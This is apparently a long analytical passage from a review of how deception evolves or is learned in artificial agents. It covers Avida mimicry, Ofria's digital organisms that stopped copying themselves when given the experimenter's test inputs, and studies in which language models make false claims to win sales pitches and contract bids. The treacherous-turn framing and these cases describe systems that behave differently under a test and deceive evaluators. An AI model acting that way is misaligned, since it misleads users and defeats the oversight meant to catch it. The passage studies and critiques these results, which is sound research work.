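In most of the models described so far, individuals inherit a few numbers that each control one trait. In Avida, a software system for studying evolution, they inherit computer programs, and a mutation can change anything from how they move to how they copy themselves. Misleading behaviour evolved in at least two Avida experiments. In one, harmless prey evolved to look poisonous. In another, organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever the experimenter tested how fast they could replicate.

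### Programs that copy themselves

Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, trace Avida to 1993, when Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it at the California Institute of Technology. It followed Tierra, whose organisms became shorter because short programs take less time to copy. Some lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead.

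An Avida organism consists of a list of simple instructions and a virtual processor that runs them. The list is the organism's genome, and the instructions act as genes. Some of them compare or combine numbers, while others sense the surroundings, move the organism or copy a line of the genome. To reproduce, an organism copies its genome line by line into new memory and then splits off the copy, which starts running as a separate organism. Copying sometimes introduces a wrong, missing or extra instruction. Most of these mutations are harmful, but a few make the offspring reproduce faster.

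Avida normally has no fitness function. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* stresses that users do not set an organism's copying rate, which depends on what its genome does in a given environment.

Users can, however, decide what helps an organism reproduce. They can reward tasks with processor time, so that an organism runs faster if, for example, it reads random numbers from its environment and outputs the result of a logical operation on them. They can also require organisms to gather enough food before they reproduce. Ofria's organisms could speed up by performing tasks, while the mimics and their predators needed food to reproduce.

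Quite complex tasks can evolve in this way. Discover (2005) describes an experiment in which the hardest task was comparing two numbers bit by bit. The shortest program that Ofria could write for it had 19 lines, but the ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved when the researchers stopped rewarding simpler tasks. Lehman and colleagues mention two cases in which a mutation halved an organism's fitness but allowed a later mutation to complete the task. Avida organisms can therefore sometimes cross a fitness valley, which the most consistent poison-marking robots never did.

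### Poisonous prey and harmless mimics

Many poisonous animals have conspicuous colours that predators avoid, and some harmless species have evolved to look like them. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. Its origin is hard to study because living predators already respond to such colours. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, therefore used Avida to evolve predators that had no such response to begin with. (Kenna Lehmann, who led this study, is not the Joel Lehman who led the collection of anecdotes.)

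The prey lived on a grid of 251 × 251 cells and ate food that grew back. Every organism had to gather 10 units of resources before it could reproduce. Predators arose later, when mutations gave some prey an attack instruction that let them kill an organism in the next cell and take a quarter of the resources it had gathered.

The program assigned each prey organism to one of three classes at birth. Half were poisonous, a quarter were safe to eat, and a quarter were potential mimics, which were also safe. Predators could see each prey organism's class. A potential mimic could display a different class only if it had acquired the necessary instruction through mutation. The same instruction did nothing in other prey.

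A predator that ate poisonous prey lost some of its own resources, and the "poison level" determined how much. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a predator with 9 units that eats poisonous prey at a poison level of 0.1. It loses 10% of its store and is left with 8.1 units, so it needs another 1.9 to reproduce. Since it gets only a quarter of what its victims have gathered, it would have to eat eight young prey with 1 unit each. (Elsewhere, the article describes the loss as a fraction of what the prey had gathered, so the exact rule is unclear.)

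Lehmann and colleagues tested nine poison levels between 0.01 and 1.0. At each level, 30 populations evolved for about 4,200 generations.

### How much poison it took

The appearance of the poisonous prey was a cue, since the program assigned it at birth and the poisonous prey could not change it.

Each class could have at most 1,000 members. Lehmann and colleagues inferred that predators were avoiding poisonous prey if at least 800 of those prey were alive at the end of a run. By this measure, predators rarely evolved to use the cue at poison levels below 0.2, but nearly always did above 0.2, and in all 30 populations at every level from 0.4 up.

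Predators were also more numerous when the poison was stronger, because strong poison led them to evolve a more selective diet that wasted fewer resources. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that predators would have benefited from avoiding weak poison too, but that selection was too weak for this to evolve in the time available.

False signalling became common at about the same point. Mimics evolved to change their appearance in every population, but at poison levels of 0.1 and 0.2 they showed no clear preference for looking poisonous. That would make sense if predators paid little attention to appearance, because a mimic would then gain little from looking poisonous. At 0.3 and 0.4, mimics clearly preferred to look poisonous, and they survived better than the safe prey, which could not disguise themselves.

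Mimicry in turn made the cue less useful to predators. Because all three classes had the same maximum size, mimics that predators left alone could become about as common as poisonous prey. Suppose half of all poisonous-looking prey are mimics, and a predator has 9 units. It gains 1 unit from eating a mimic that has gathered 4, and loses 0.9 from eating a poisonous organism at a poison level of 0.1, so attacking poisonous-looking prey is slightly better on average than leaving them alone. At a level of 0.3, it would lose 2.7 from eating a poisonous organism, and attacking would be worse than leaving them alone. Without mimics, attacking poisonous-looking prey would reduce the predator's resources at any poison level.

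In a further experiment that fits this reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues prevented mimics from changing their appearance, and predators evolved to use the cue at lower poison levels. Mimicry therefore raised the poison level at which the cue became worth using, but predators still used the cue once the poison was strong enough.

Even when the poison was strong, the share of mimics that looked poisonous levelled off below 100%. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to frequency dependence, meaning that the value of a disguise depends on how many others use it. If one kind of edible prey becomes very common, predators that hunt it do well, and other disguises become more useful.

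The exact thresholds depend on the settings. In a preprint of *From Cues to Signals*, Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2013) let predators take all of a victim's resources instead of a quarter. Both the use of the cue and the preference for looking poisonous then appeared at a poison level of 0.1. Better-fed predators reproduce faster, which may have given them more chances to evolve a selective attack, even though a predator that gets more from each safe meal can also better tolerate an occasional poisonous one. The two versions differ in other ways too. In the preprint, predators drove 14 populations to extinction, so the later version blocked attacks whenever the total number of prey fell too low.

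### Instructions that the experimenters supplied

The experimenters supplied the main parts of the communication system. They made the classes visible, gave mimics an instruction for changing their appearance, and provided eight modifiers that could follow an attack instruction and restrict which prey it worked on. A predator without a modifier attacked whatever was in front of it, but adding one made the attack fail unless the prey had the required appearance.

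The organisms evolved ways of using these parts. The first organisms moved around at random, ate and reproduced. Their descendants acquired the attack instruction, some also acquired modifiers that spared poisonous prey, and mimics acquired the disguise. Since a single mutation can insert an instruction, a selective attack or a disguise may have been only one or two mutations away. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when selection favours mimicry, but provides little evidence about how an animal's body comes to resemble another's.

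A mimic in Avida switched from one appearance to another in a single step, and no intermediate appearance existed. This weakens Lehmann and colleagues' argument that their results support a more gradual origin of mimicry than some biologists propose. Those biologists think that mimicry must begin with a large change that makes a harmless species look roughly like a poisonous one, after which smaller changes improve the likeness.

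Lehmann and colleagues came closest to testing a partial resemblance in a set of runs where the disguise worked only 10% of the time. In the other 90% of encounters, predators recognized the prey as a mimic. They conclude that even such poor mimicry evolved when the poison was moderate or strong. However, at poison levels of 0.3 and above, the share of mimics that looked poisonous was only 29% to 41% of the share with a perfect disguise, compared with 58% at 0.1 and 73% at 0.2. More mimics may still have looked poisonous when the poison was strong, as happened with a perfect disguise, but these ratios alone are not enough to confirm it.

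At the two highest poison levels in the preprint, mimics whose disguise worked 25% of the time were more likely to look poisonous than those with a perfect disguise. This did not happen at any poison level in the later experiment, where the disguise was less accurate.

The fixed shares of newborn prey also protected the system from collapse, because half of all newborn prey were poisonous no matter how many mimics there were. The poisonous prey also could not evolve a new appearance to distinguish themselves from their mimics, although a real species might.

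### Playing dead in the test

The second case arose from research on high mutation rates. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes an effect called "survival of the flattest", which researchers first demonstrated in Avida. When mutations are frequent, organisms that copy themselves slowly but tolerate mutations well can outcompete faster organisms that are easily damaged by mutations.

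Ofria wanted to study this tolerance on its own, but his organisms could also evolve to perform tasks that earned them processor time and made them copy themselves faster. He therefore tried to remove every mutation that increased an organism's copying rate.

Lehman and colleagues report that the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied faster than their parents and kept the rest. Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

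Ofria discovered that the test always gave organisms the same input numbers, while the main population received random ones. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. A mutant that made no copies during the test was not faster than its parent, so it passed and returned to the population, where it received other numbers and copied itself at full speed.

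Lehman and colleagues do not explain how this behaviour first spread, but the test may have helped preserve it. If the system tested parents and mutants in the same way, mutants of a parent that made no copies in the test could acquire any number of improvements and still pass, as long as they made no copies there either. A mutant that lost the behaviour would copy itself in the test, appear faster than its parent and be deleted.

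An earlier account in Discover differs. It reports that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, but does not mention that they stopped copying themselves. This version makes the origin of the behaviour easier to explain. If a mutation made an organism perform a new task only when it did not receive the test's numbers, it would immediately copy itself faster in the main population and still pass the test. Stopping all copying in the test would bring no such immediate benefit.

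Ofria first tried to fix this by giving organisms random numbers in the test as well. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and so passing. If it passed, it then had a 50% chance of performing the task in the main population and copying itself faster.

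A test that catches such a mutant half the time is a weak barrier, because similar mutations keep occurring. If ten mutants with the same new ability each take the test once, the chance that it catches all ten is 1 in 1,024.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population, rather than in a separate test, and removing any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer benefit from behaving differently in a test, because the system now measured the same behaviour that determined how many offspring they left.

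Another anecdote from the same collection had a simpler fix. Researchers wanted neural networks to learn to tell food from poison, but they always presented the two in alternation, so the networks evolved to eat every second object without identifying any. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem, because a network then had to identify an object to know whether to eat it. Ofria's random inputs stopped organisms from telling the test apart from the main population, but each mutant could still pass by luck.

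The evidence for Ofria's story is much weaker than the evidence for the mimicry experiment. The story is his recollection of an experiment he ran, with no published time series, number of replicates or analysis of the evolved programs, so it is unclear how long copying rates stayed flat, how quickly they rose, or whether the same thing happened in more than one population. The later journal version by Lehman and colleagues repeats the story without adding data. The Discover article shows that Ofria was already telling it in 2005, but he is the source of both accounts, so neither independently confirms the other.

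The story has nevertheless attracted attention outside artificial life. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, connects it with a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people are monitoring it and pursues a different goal once they stop. The organisms did behave differently inside and outside the test, but this required only instructions whose effect depended on the input or on chance, not a hidden goal.

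### Receivers that could and could not adapt

The mimics, Ofria's organisms and the unrelated robots that evolved to stop emitting light at the food all benefited because a receiver lacked accurate information. The three cases differ in what the receiver was and whether it could evolve.

| Case | Receiver | What was at stake | Could the receiver evolve in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated robots | Other robots in the group | A place at the food | Yes, and its attraction to blue light weakened |
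| Mimics | Predators | The mimic's life and the resources it had gathered | Yes, but it still avoided poisonous-looking prey when the poison was strong |
| Ofria's organisms | The experimenter's test | Survival of mutants that copied themselves faster | No, so Ofria had to change it |

The robots and the predators probably responded differently because ignoring the information would have hurt the predators more. As the robots hid their light, it became a poorer guide to the food, so a robot that ignored it lost little. A predator that ignored appearance would still have eaten poisonous prey, since the experimenters kept supplying them. Like the animats that heeded exaggerated threats, the predators did better with partly false information than with none.

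This helps explain why Mitri classes mimicry as unreliable but not deceptive. A predator that spares a mimic misses a meal, so it would be better off if that mimic had no disguise. But if the shared appearance of mimics and poisonous prey counts as a single signal, predators benefit from responding to it. Whether mimicry is deceptive by Mitri's definition therefore depends on whether the mimics are considered alone or together with the poisonous prey they resemble.

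Predators in Avida can also adapt to their prey in other ways. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes arms races in which both sides became more capable, and chases in which each kept changing its behaviour in response to the other. Predators in the mimicry experiment had fewer options because they could not sense any difference between a perfect mimic and poisonous prey. They could only avoid both or risk eating both.

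Ofria's test deleted organisms, much as a predator would, but it had nothing to gain or lose by catching the right ones. Mitri's definitions of unreliable and deceptive signals therefore do not apply to it. If a population of predators had used the same test to find prey, any predator with a better test would have caught more and left more offspring. Ofria's test stayed the same while the organisms evolved, until he noticed their copying rates rising and changed the test himself.

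## Neural agents and language models under competition

Artificial agents can also come to mislead each other without being bred. A program can train a single neural network by adjusting its weights slightly after each attempt, and a language model can rewrite its own instructions while its weights stay the same. Researchers have put both kinds of system into competition for rewards, customers and contracts.

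The small networks in these experiments started with random weights, so their first signals meant nothing. The language models could make false claims before competition began, so their initial rate of false claims matters as much as their final rate.

### Learning to signal when interests conflict

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, and a program adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains why agents trained this way may fail to communicate when their interests diverge. The sender can lie because sending a message does not itself lower its reward or commit it to any action, and the message has no built-in link to what the sender does. If senders pass on only what benefits themselves, receivers have less reason to pay attention. The Lausanne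 robots' attraction to blue light weakened for a similar reason.

Until 2021, the machine-learning literature had only negative results for competing agents that tried to learn communication by standard reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that such agents could learn to communicate, using a game with an adjustable amount of conflict. The sender and receiver have targets a fixed angle apart on a circle. The sender knows where its target is and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent loses more the further that point is from its own target.

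A receiver that guesses at random ends up 90° from either target on average. If the targets are 60° apart and the sender reveals its target, the receiver can work out its own and pick it. That choice is only 60° from the sender's target, so both do better than with a guess. If the targets are 180° apart, the sender loses a degree for every degree the receiver gains, so it has no reason to be informative.

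The agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more, and they learned to communicate even when they partly conflicted. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, where the sender influences the receiver at the receiver's expense. Their distinction resembles Mitri's test of whether receivers would do better without a signal.

They also studied a negotiation game. Communication emerged only when both agents benefited from it, as Noble's condition for a stable signal would predict. One agent learned to mask its proposals so that its opponent could learn less from them. This is information suppression, and it came from changes to one network's weights during training, without a population of competing genomes.

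It can be hard to tell whether trained agents communicate at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), pairs of agents could send each other messages without penalty before acting in simple games. By several common measures, their messages looked more informative than random ones. But if a network uses the same internal features to choose its message and its move, the two can match even when the other agent ignores the message. A better test is to block the messages and see whether the other agent behaves differently, much as Montes-Gonzalez did with the e-pucks' signals.

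### Imitating a signal that already works

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, used both evolution and reinforcement learning on the same kind of signalling task. Two agents on a grid earned points when both stood on a resource's square at the same time. Resources sometimes emitted signals, and an agent could detect a signal's direction but not its source. In some runs, agents could therefore call their partner by imitating a resource.

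The agents shared their rewards, so neither gained by misleading the other. The experiment involved imitation, which is also how the harmless prey in Avida misled predators.

Cope and McBurney first show mathematically why communication can be hard to learn even when both agents would benefit. Suppose a speaker earns the pair a reward u whenever it stays silent, and the listener earns 1 for guessing which of n states the world is in. A silent pair earns on average

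α = u + 1/n

A pair that signals does better than a silent one only if its signals let the listener guess correctly with probability above α. With u = 0.5 and n = 4, α is 0.75. Signals that raise the listener's accuracy from 25% to 60% are therefore informative, but the pair still does worse than a silent one. If listeners already respond to the resources' signals, only the speaker has to change, which makes a large enough improvement more likely.

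In the evolutionary version, a population of 256 networks evolved by mutation and selection. Seven of ten runs failed when agents could imitate resources, and seven of ten failed when they could not, so imitation did not make success more common. Cope and McBurney report that imitation had a significant effect on how communication emerged, but that comparison includes only three successful runs in each condition.

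The small grid was much too easy for the reinforcement learning agents, so they trained on a larger one, where resources had five different signals. All the runs succeeded. Agents that could imitate one of the five signals earned 11.9 on average, those that could imitate none earned 9.8, and those that could send only the resources' signals earned 8.5. The scores without imitation varied so much (a standard deviation of 7.9) that the difference between 11.9 and 9.8 could easily be due to chance.

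In the runs with one shared signal, agents imitated resources much more often as their performance began to rise, and less often once it levelled off. Cope and McBurney's explanation is that the best strategies require knowing whether a signal comes from a partner or a resource. The agents had a common interest in removing confusion between the two, unlike the Avida mimics, which depended on being mistaken for something else.

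### Models that can mislead from the start

Recent language models, which learn from human writing, can mislead other agents without further training. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game in which one language-model agent received the true values of several cells and reported on them to a second agent. The second agent chose a cell using only that report, and the first then chose from what was left. The first agent often reported a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2, so the second took the overrated cells and left the better ones for the first.

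The effect was false signalling, and the small distortions kept the reports believable. But the game lasted four rounds, and its eight repetitions were independent. The results are evidence of what these models do when they have the opportunity, but we can learn little from them about how competition changes the models.

The same problem arises with games that give players a reason to lie. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents played *Among Us*, in which some players secretly work against the others. The paper treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. It also cites earlier research as evidence that reinforcement learning can promote deceptive signals even in cooperative games, but its own players had roles that rewarded deception from the start.

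*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) quotes a 1988 definition of deception as "false communication that benefits the communicator". An experiment can measure the falsehood and the benefit separately without establishing that the falsehood produced the benefit. Both of the larger experiments on language models under competition have this weakness.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by rewarding them for pleasing an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

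The same model wrote two competing drafts for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated audience members read both drafts and each chose one. Each member was a copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a character from a short biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model to make the winning draft more likely and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each model went through the training examples once.

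After training, each model competed against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o also checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the campaign statements and posts for unsupported numbers. Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for training on winning drafts alone and the second for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
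|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |

The trained models usually won more often and made more unsupported claims, but the abstract makes this pattern look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both for Llama but from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

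The flagged texts were also rare, which the percentages don't show. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged exactly 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the remaining check.

The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's social media posts. The number of posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the three checks gave nearly the same result. For Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57.

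For campaign statements and posts, GPT-4o checked whether the text contained any number that was not in the source. This test would count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation but miss an invented endorsement that contained no number. One trained model changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80, which is wrong but much less serious than the fabrications that the word "disinformation" suggests. In a clearer example, from the sales task, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

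El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 20 examples of each type of problem, and for most types they agreed on 18. This suggests that GPT-4o handles obvious cases well, but ten negative examples are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, GPT-4o would wrongly flag about ten of 1,024 pitches, roughly as many as it flagged in total for the untrained Qwen.

(Two other measures also rose, populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Neither is a measure of deception.)

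### How much the false claims earned

The extra false claims could have produced only a small part of Llama's extra sales. With text feedback, its rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points and its win rate by 5.93. Even if every additional misleading pitch won a sale that would otherwise have been lost, these pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation attributes at most 3.13 points of the 7.51-point gain to additional false claims. These limits assume that GPT-4o caught most of the false claims. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer unsupported claims.

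El and Zou describe the harmful behaviour as a by-product of training for success. That seems right, and it makes these models different from the mimics in Avida, whose disguise spread because predators responded to it. A model trained on vivid, specific pitches may add a detail such as "silicone" because specific pitches tend to win, whether or not that detail persuades anyone.

Competition may not have caused the rise. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals but did not train any on randomly chosen drafts. Such a control would separate the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing from the effect of the audience's preferences.

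They repeated the experiment with a different audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. In most cases, the models won over this audience at least as well as the original one, but false claims did not increase as consistently. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average, while unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not rise on average. With text feedback, Qwen gained 7.75 points in sales while its misrepresentation rose by 6.0%, which was well within the variation between checks. By these measures, commercial success therefore did not have to conflict with honesty.

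The trained Llama's product descriptions also persuaded real people. In a survey, 38 participants preferred them in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the simulated result. El and Zou calculated a p-value of 0.00016 by treating all 925 choices as independent, but the choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the p-value is probably too small. Participants chose the description that made them more likely to buy, so the survey does not show whether any of them had formed a false belief.

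### Bidders that rewrote their own strategy

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let language models revise written instructions without changing the models' weights. They tested six models that ranked near the top of a leaderboard in October 2025, using 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, prices and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose between the bids using only the agents' statements. Another copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compared each statement with the agent's private profile and counted the false claims.

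In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but would charge $6,500. Neither can honestly offer to meet both requirements. The client is also told to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet them, so a false promise has an advantage. The session ends when the client chooses, before anyone has to deliver.

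The models deceived the client from the beginning. When instructed only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, they made at least one false claim in between 84% and 94% of sessions. When explicitly permitted to misrepresent their profiles, they did so in 90% to 98%.

One agent then revised its strategy after a session. It saw whether it had won and what the client thought, reflected on what it could have done better, and rewrote its instructions. Its opponent did not revise anything. With permission to deceive, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56, or from 6 wins in 50 scenarios to 28. The results without permission were similar:

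| Model | Win rate, before and after | Share of sessions with a false claim, before and after | Share of turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08, 0.44 | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.52, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02, 0.32 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.06, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.48 |
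| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.54, 0.70 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by refining their lies. The agents did make false claims in more of their turns, but the average share of sessions with a false claim rose only from 0.88 to 0.94, while the average win rate rose more than sixfold. For Qwen with permission to deceive, they report that false claims per session rose along with the win rate, but their own figures show a slight fall, from 3.88 to 3.82. The revised strategies may have contained better lies, or just better sales pitches.

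Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the article's description. The "before" figures come from a setting in which each agent makes a single proposal. With one turn per session, the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one, but the table lists these shares for Qwen as 0.52 and 0.88 respectively.

The win rates in that setting are also odd. The client's instructions require it to pick one of the two bidders, but no model won more than 12% of the time as bidder A or 8% as bidder B, so the client presumably rejected both in most sessions. In longer debates between agents that had not revised anything, the two bidders' win rates add up to 1, and one agent won 94% of the time. The revision procedure uses five-round sessions, and if the "after" figures come from those, the change of format could explain much of the improvement.

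Ying and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments against those of two human experts in 50 sessions. The experts agreed with 96% of the client's choices and with most of the auditor's decisions about individual turns, so the high starting rate of deception is probably real.

Ying and colleagues define deception as intentional, but the auditor only checks for discrepancies between a statement and a profile. They use the agents' written reflections as evidence of intent. After a revision without guidance, Gemini's reflections expressed a choice to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%. The Lausanne controllers had nothing comparable, because they held no description of the truth that a lamp could contradict. However, a written reflection is itself a model output and may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its bid.

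### Testing the claim of evolutionary stability

The article calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy" that emerges spontaneously, which would mean that a few honest bidders could not displace it. If E(X, Y) is the average payoff to strategy X against strategy Y, deception (D) is stable against honesty (H) when

E(D, D) > E(H, D)

When two equally good deceivers compete for one contract, each wins half the time, so E(D, D) is 0.5. Deception is then stable if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against deceivers.

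Ying and colleagues did not measure this. They had their agents revise their strategy exactly once, to isolate the effect of a single improvement. The study had no population in which one strategy could become more common than another, and it did not test a few honest bidders entering a market full of deceivers. Deception also did not emerge from an honest starting point, since it was already present in more than four out of five sessions.

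The closest thing to an invasion test, however, suggests that an honest strategy could spread among deceivers. In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, some agents received advice before they revised their strategy. Gemini, advised to win without lying, won every contract, and Kimi, advised to deceive, won 90%. If Gemini's opponents were the usual unrevised bidders, most of them were deceivers, and a strategy that always beat them would spread.

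However, Gemini's strategy was not honest. Only about 40% of its turns contained false claims, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 such claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the "rhetorical intensity" that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The advice seems to have produced agents that made more false claims in fewer turns, so the experiment has no honest strategy to compare with the deceptive one.

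This also weakens the claim that deception transfers better to new situations. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. With advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won all nine contracts. With advice to be honest, Qwen won six (67%). A difference of three contracts is little evidence for a general advantage of deception, especially if the "honest" agents were lying too.

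A proper test would need bidders that keep to their profiles, many rounds of revision, a rule for replacing unsuccessful strategies with successful ones, and a client that can change. GPT-4o, the client, judged every bid by the same instructions and never detected that a website would be a week late, so bidders could keep making the same false promises. The client also lost nothing by choosing a dishonest bidder, whereas predators in Avida lost resources when they attacked the wrong prey.

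## Whether deception arrived gradually or suddenly

The bidding agents revised their strategy only once, so comparing their behaviour before and after cannot show how it developed. The evolutionary experiments ran for hundreds or thousands of generations, and some of the researchers recorded when signals became less honest or less informative. In the best-documented case, the 2009 experiment with unrelated robots, the information in the blue light peaked at generation 16 and fell steeply over the next 30 generations. That steep fall took up a small part of the 500 generations, but it was long enough for many small changes to add up.

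### Three meanings of "gradual"

The question can apply to a single line of descent, in which a robot that lit up at the food may have had an offspring that never did, or the habit may have faded over dozens of generations. It can also apply to a population, and how long robots that stayed dark at the food took to become the majority. Or it can apply to all the replicates together, and whether the average rate of lighting up at the food fell smoothly.

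Deception can appear suddenly in one robot but spread gradually through the population. In the breeding scheme that Mitri describes, 200 robots supply the genomes for the next 1,000, so each selected robot leaves five offspring on average. Suppose that one mutation makes a robot dark at the food, and that this robot and its descendants always outrank the others. There are then about 5 dark robots after one generation, 25 after two and 625 after four, and the whole population is dark after five.

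No mutation could spread faster than that, and most would spread more slowly because a robot's rank also depends on luck. If dark feeders leave one and a half times as many offspring as the others, a single mutant's descendants need about 17 generations to make up half the population. A sudden change in one family would then look gradual in the population.

The first genomes were random, so some of the first robots must have been dark at the food by chance. Selection could have darkened the population just by favouring their descendants, without any change within those families. Strong selection for finding food would soon have eliminated many of the original dark families, so new mutations probably mattered too, but the published results do not separate the two effects.

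### How an average can hide jumps

Mitri and colleagues plotted how often robots lit up at the food as an average over 20 replicates. Suppose that robots in every replicate lit up there 50% of the time until some random generation between 16 and 52, and 10% of the time from the next generation on. (This is faster than a single new mutation could spread, but an extreme case makes the problem easier to see.)

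Each time one replicate drops by 0.4, the average over 20 replicates drops by 0.02. Twenty such drops over 36 generations lower the average by 0.4 in total, or about 0.011 per generation. With a little noise added, the average curve would look like a steady decline, although no population declined steadily.

A very regular decline in the average is weak evidence of gradual change. Between generations 16 and 46, the information index had a rank correlation of −0.997 with time, where −1 would mean that it fell every generation. But 20 sudden drops at random times, with no change between them, would typically produce a correlation of about −0.99.

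The spread between replicates is more useful. Halfway through the imaginary decline, ten replicates are at 0.5 and ten at 0.1. Each is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, so the standard deviation is 0.2 and the standard error of the average is 0.2/√20, or about 0.045.

For comparison, the standard deviation between the real replicates was 0.1 at the end of the experiment, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.022. If the replicates had differed by that much all along, jumps at random times would have raised the standard error to about 0.05 midway:

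√(0.2² + 0.1²) / √20 ≈ 0.05

Mitri and colleagues drew a band around their curve to show the standard error. If the replicates jumped at different times, the band should widen to more than twice its final width during the decline and then narrow again. A band that stayed narrow while the average fell smoothly would rule out jumps of this size at scattered times.

A wide band would be harder to interpret, because replicates would also spread apart if they declined smoothly but started at different times, or if they already differed before the decline. Such earlier differences could arise because, when a few families of good foragers took over a population, they brought along whatever lamp settings they had.

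Averaging over the robots within a population causes the same problem. If robots light up at the food 50% of the time on average, each robot may be lit about half the time, or half of them may always be lit and the other half always dark. In the second case, the average can fall smoothly as the dark robots become more common, even though no robot is ever lit only part of the time.

At the end of the 2009 experiment, 27.3% of the robots were intermediate, lighting up at the food some of the time but no more than half. This figure is what remains after subtracting the published shares of dark and often-lit robots. Lighting up was therefore not all or nothing in the last ten generations, but the mix may have been different during the decline.

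### What one mutation could do to a lamp

The robots' controller made sudden changes possible because it turned the lamp on whenever the weighted sum of its inputs was above zero. Suppose a feeding robot's food sensor contributes −0.2 to this sum and everything else contributes 0.3, so the sum is 0.1 and the lamp is on. If a mutation changes the food sensor's contribution to −0.4, the sum becomes −0.1 and the lamp is off. As long as the other inputs stay the same, shifting the weight by a tenth of its range switches the robot from always lighting its lamp at the food to never lighting it there.

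Much larger shifts were also possible. Each weight is stored in eight bits, which give 256 values between −1 and 1. In plain binary coding, flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by 2/255, or about 0.008, and flipping each higher bit changes it twice as much as flipping the one below. Flipping the top bit therefore changes the weight by 128 × 2/255, or about 1, which is half its range, and always reverses its sign.

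(The program may have used a different code. In Gray code, a common alternative in which neighbouring values differ by only one bit, flipping the top bit can move a weight by anything from 0.008 to its full range of 2. Large jumps are possible either way.)

Such mutations were common. Each bit had a 1% chance of mutating, so about ten of the 1,000 robots in each new generation had a flipped top bit in the gene that connects the food sensor to the lamp.

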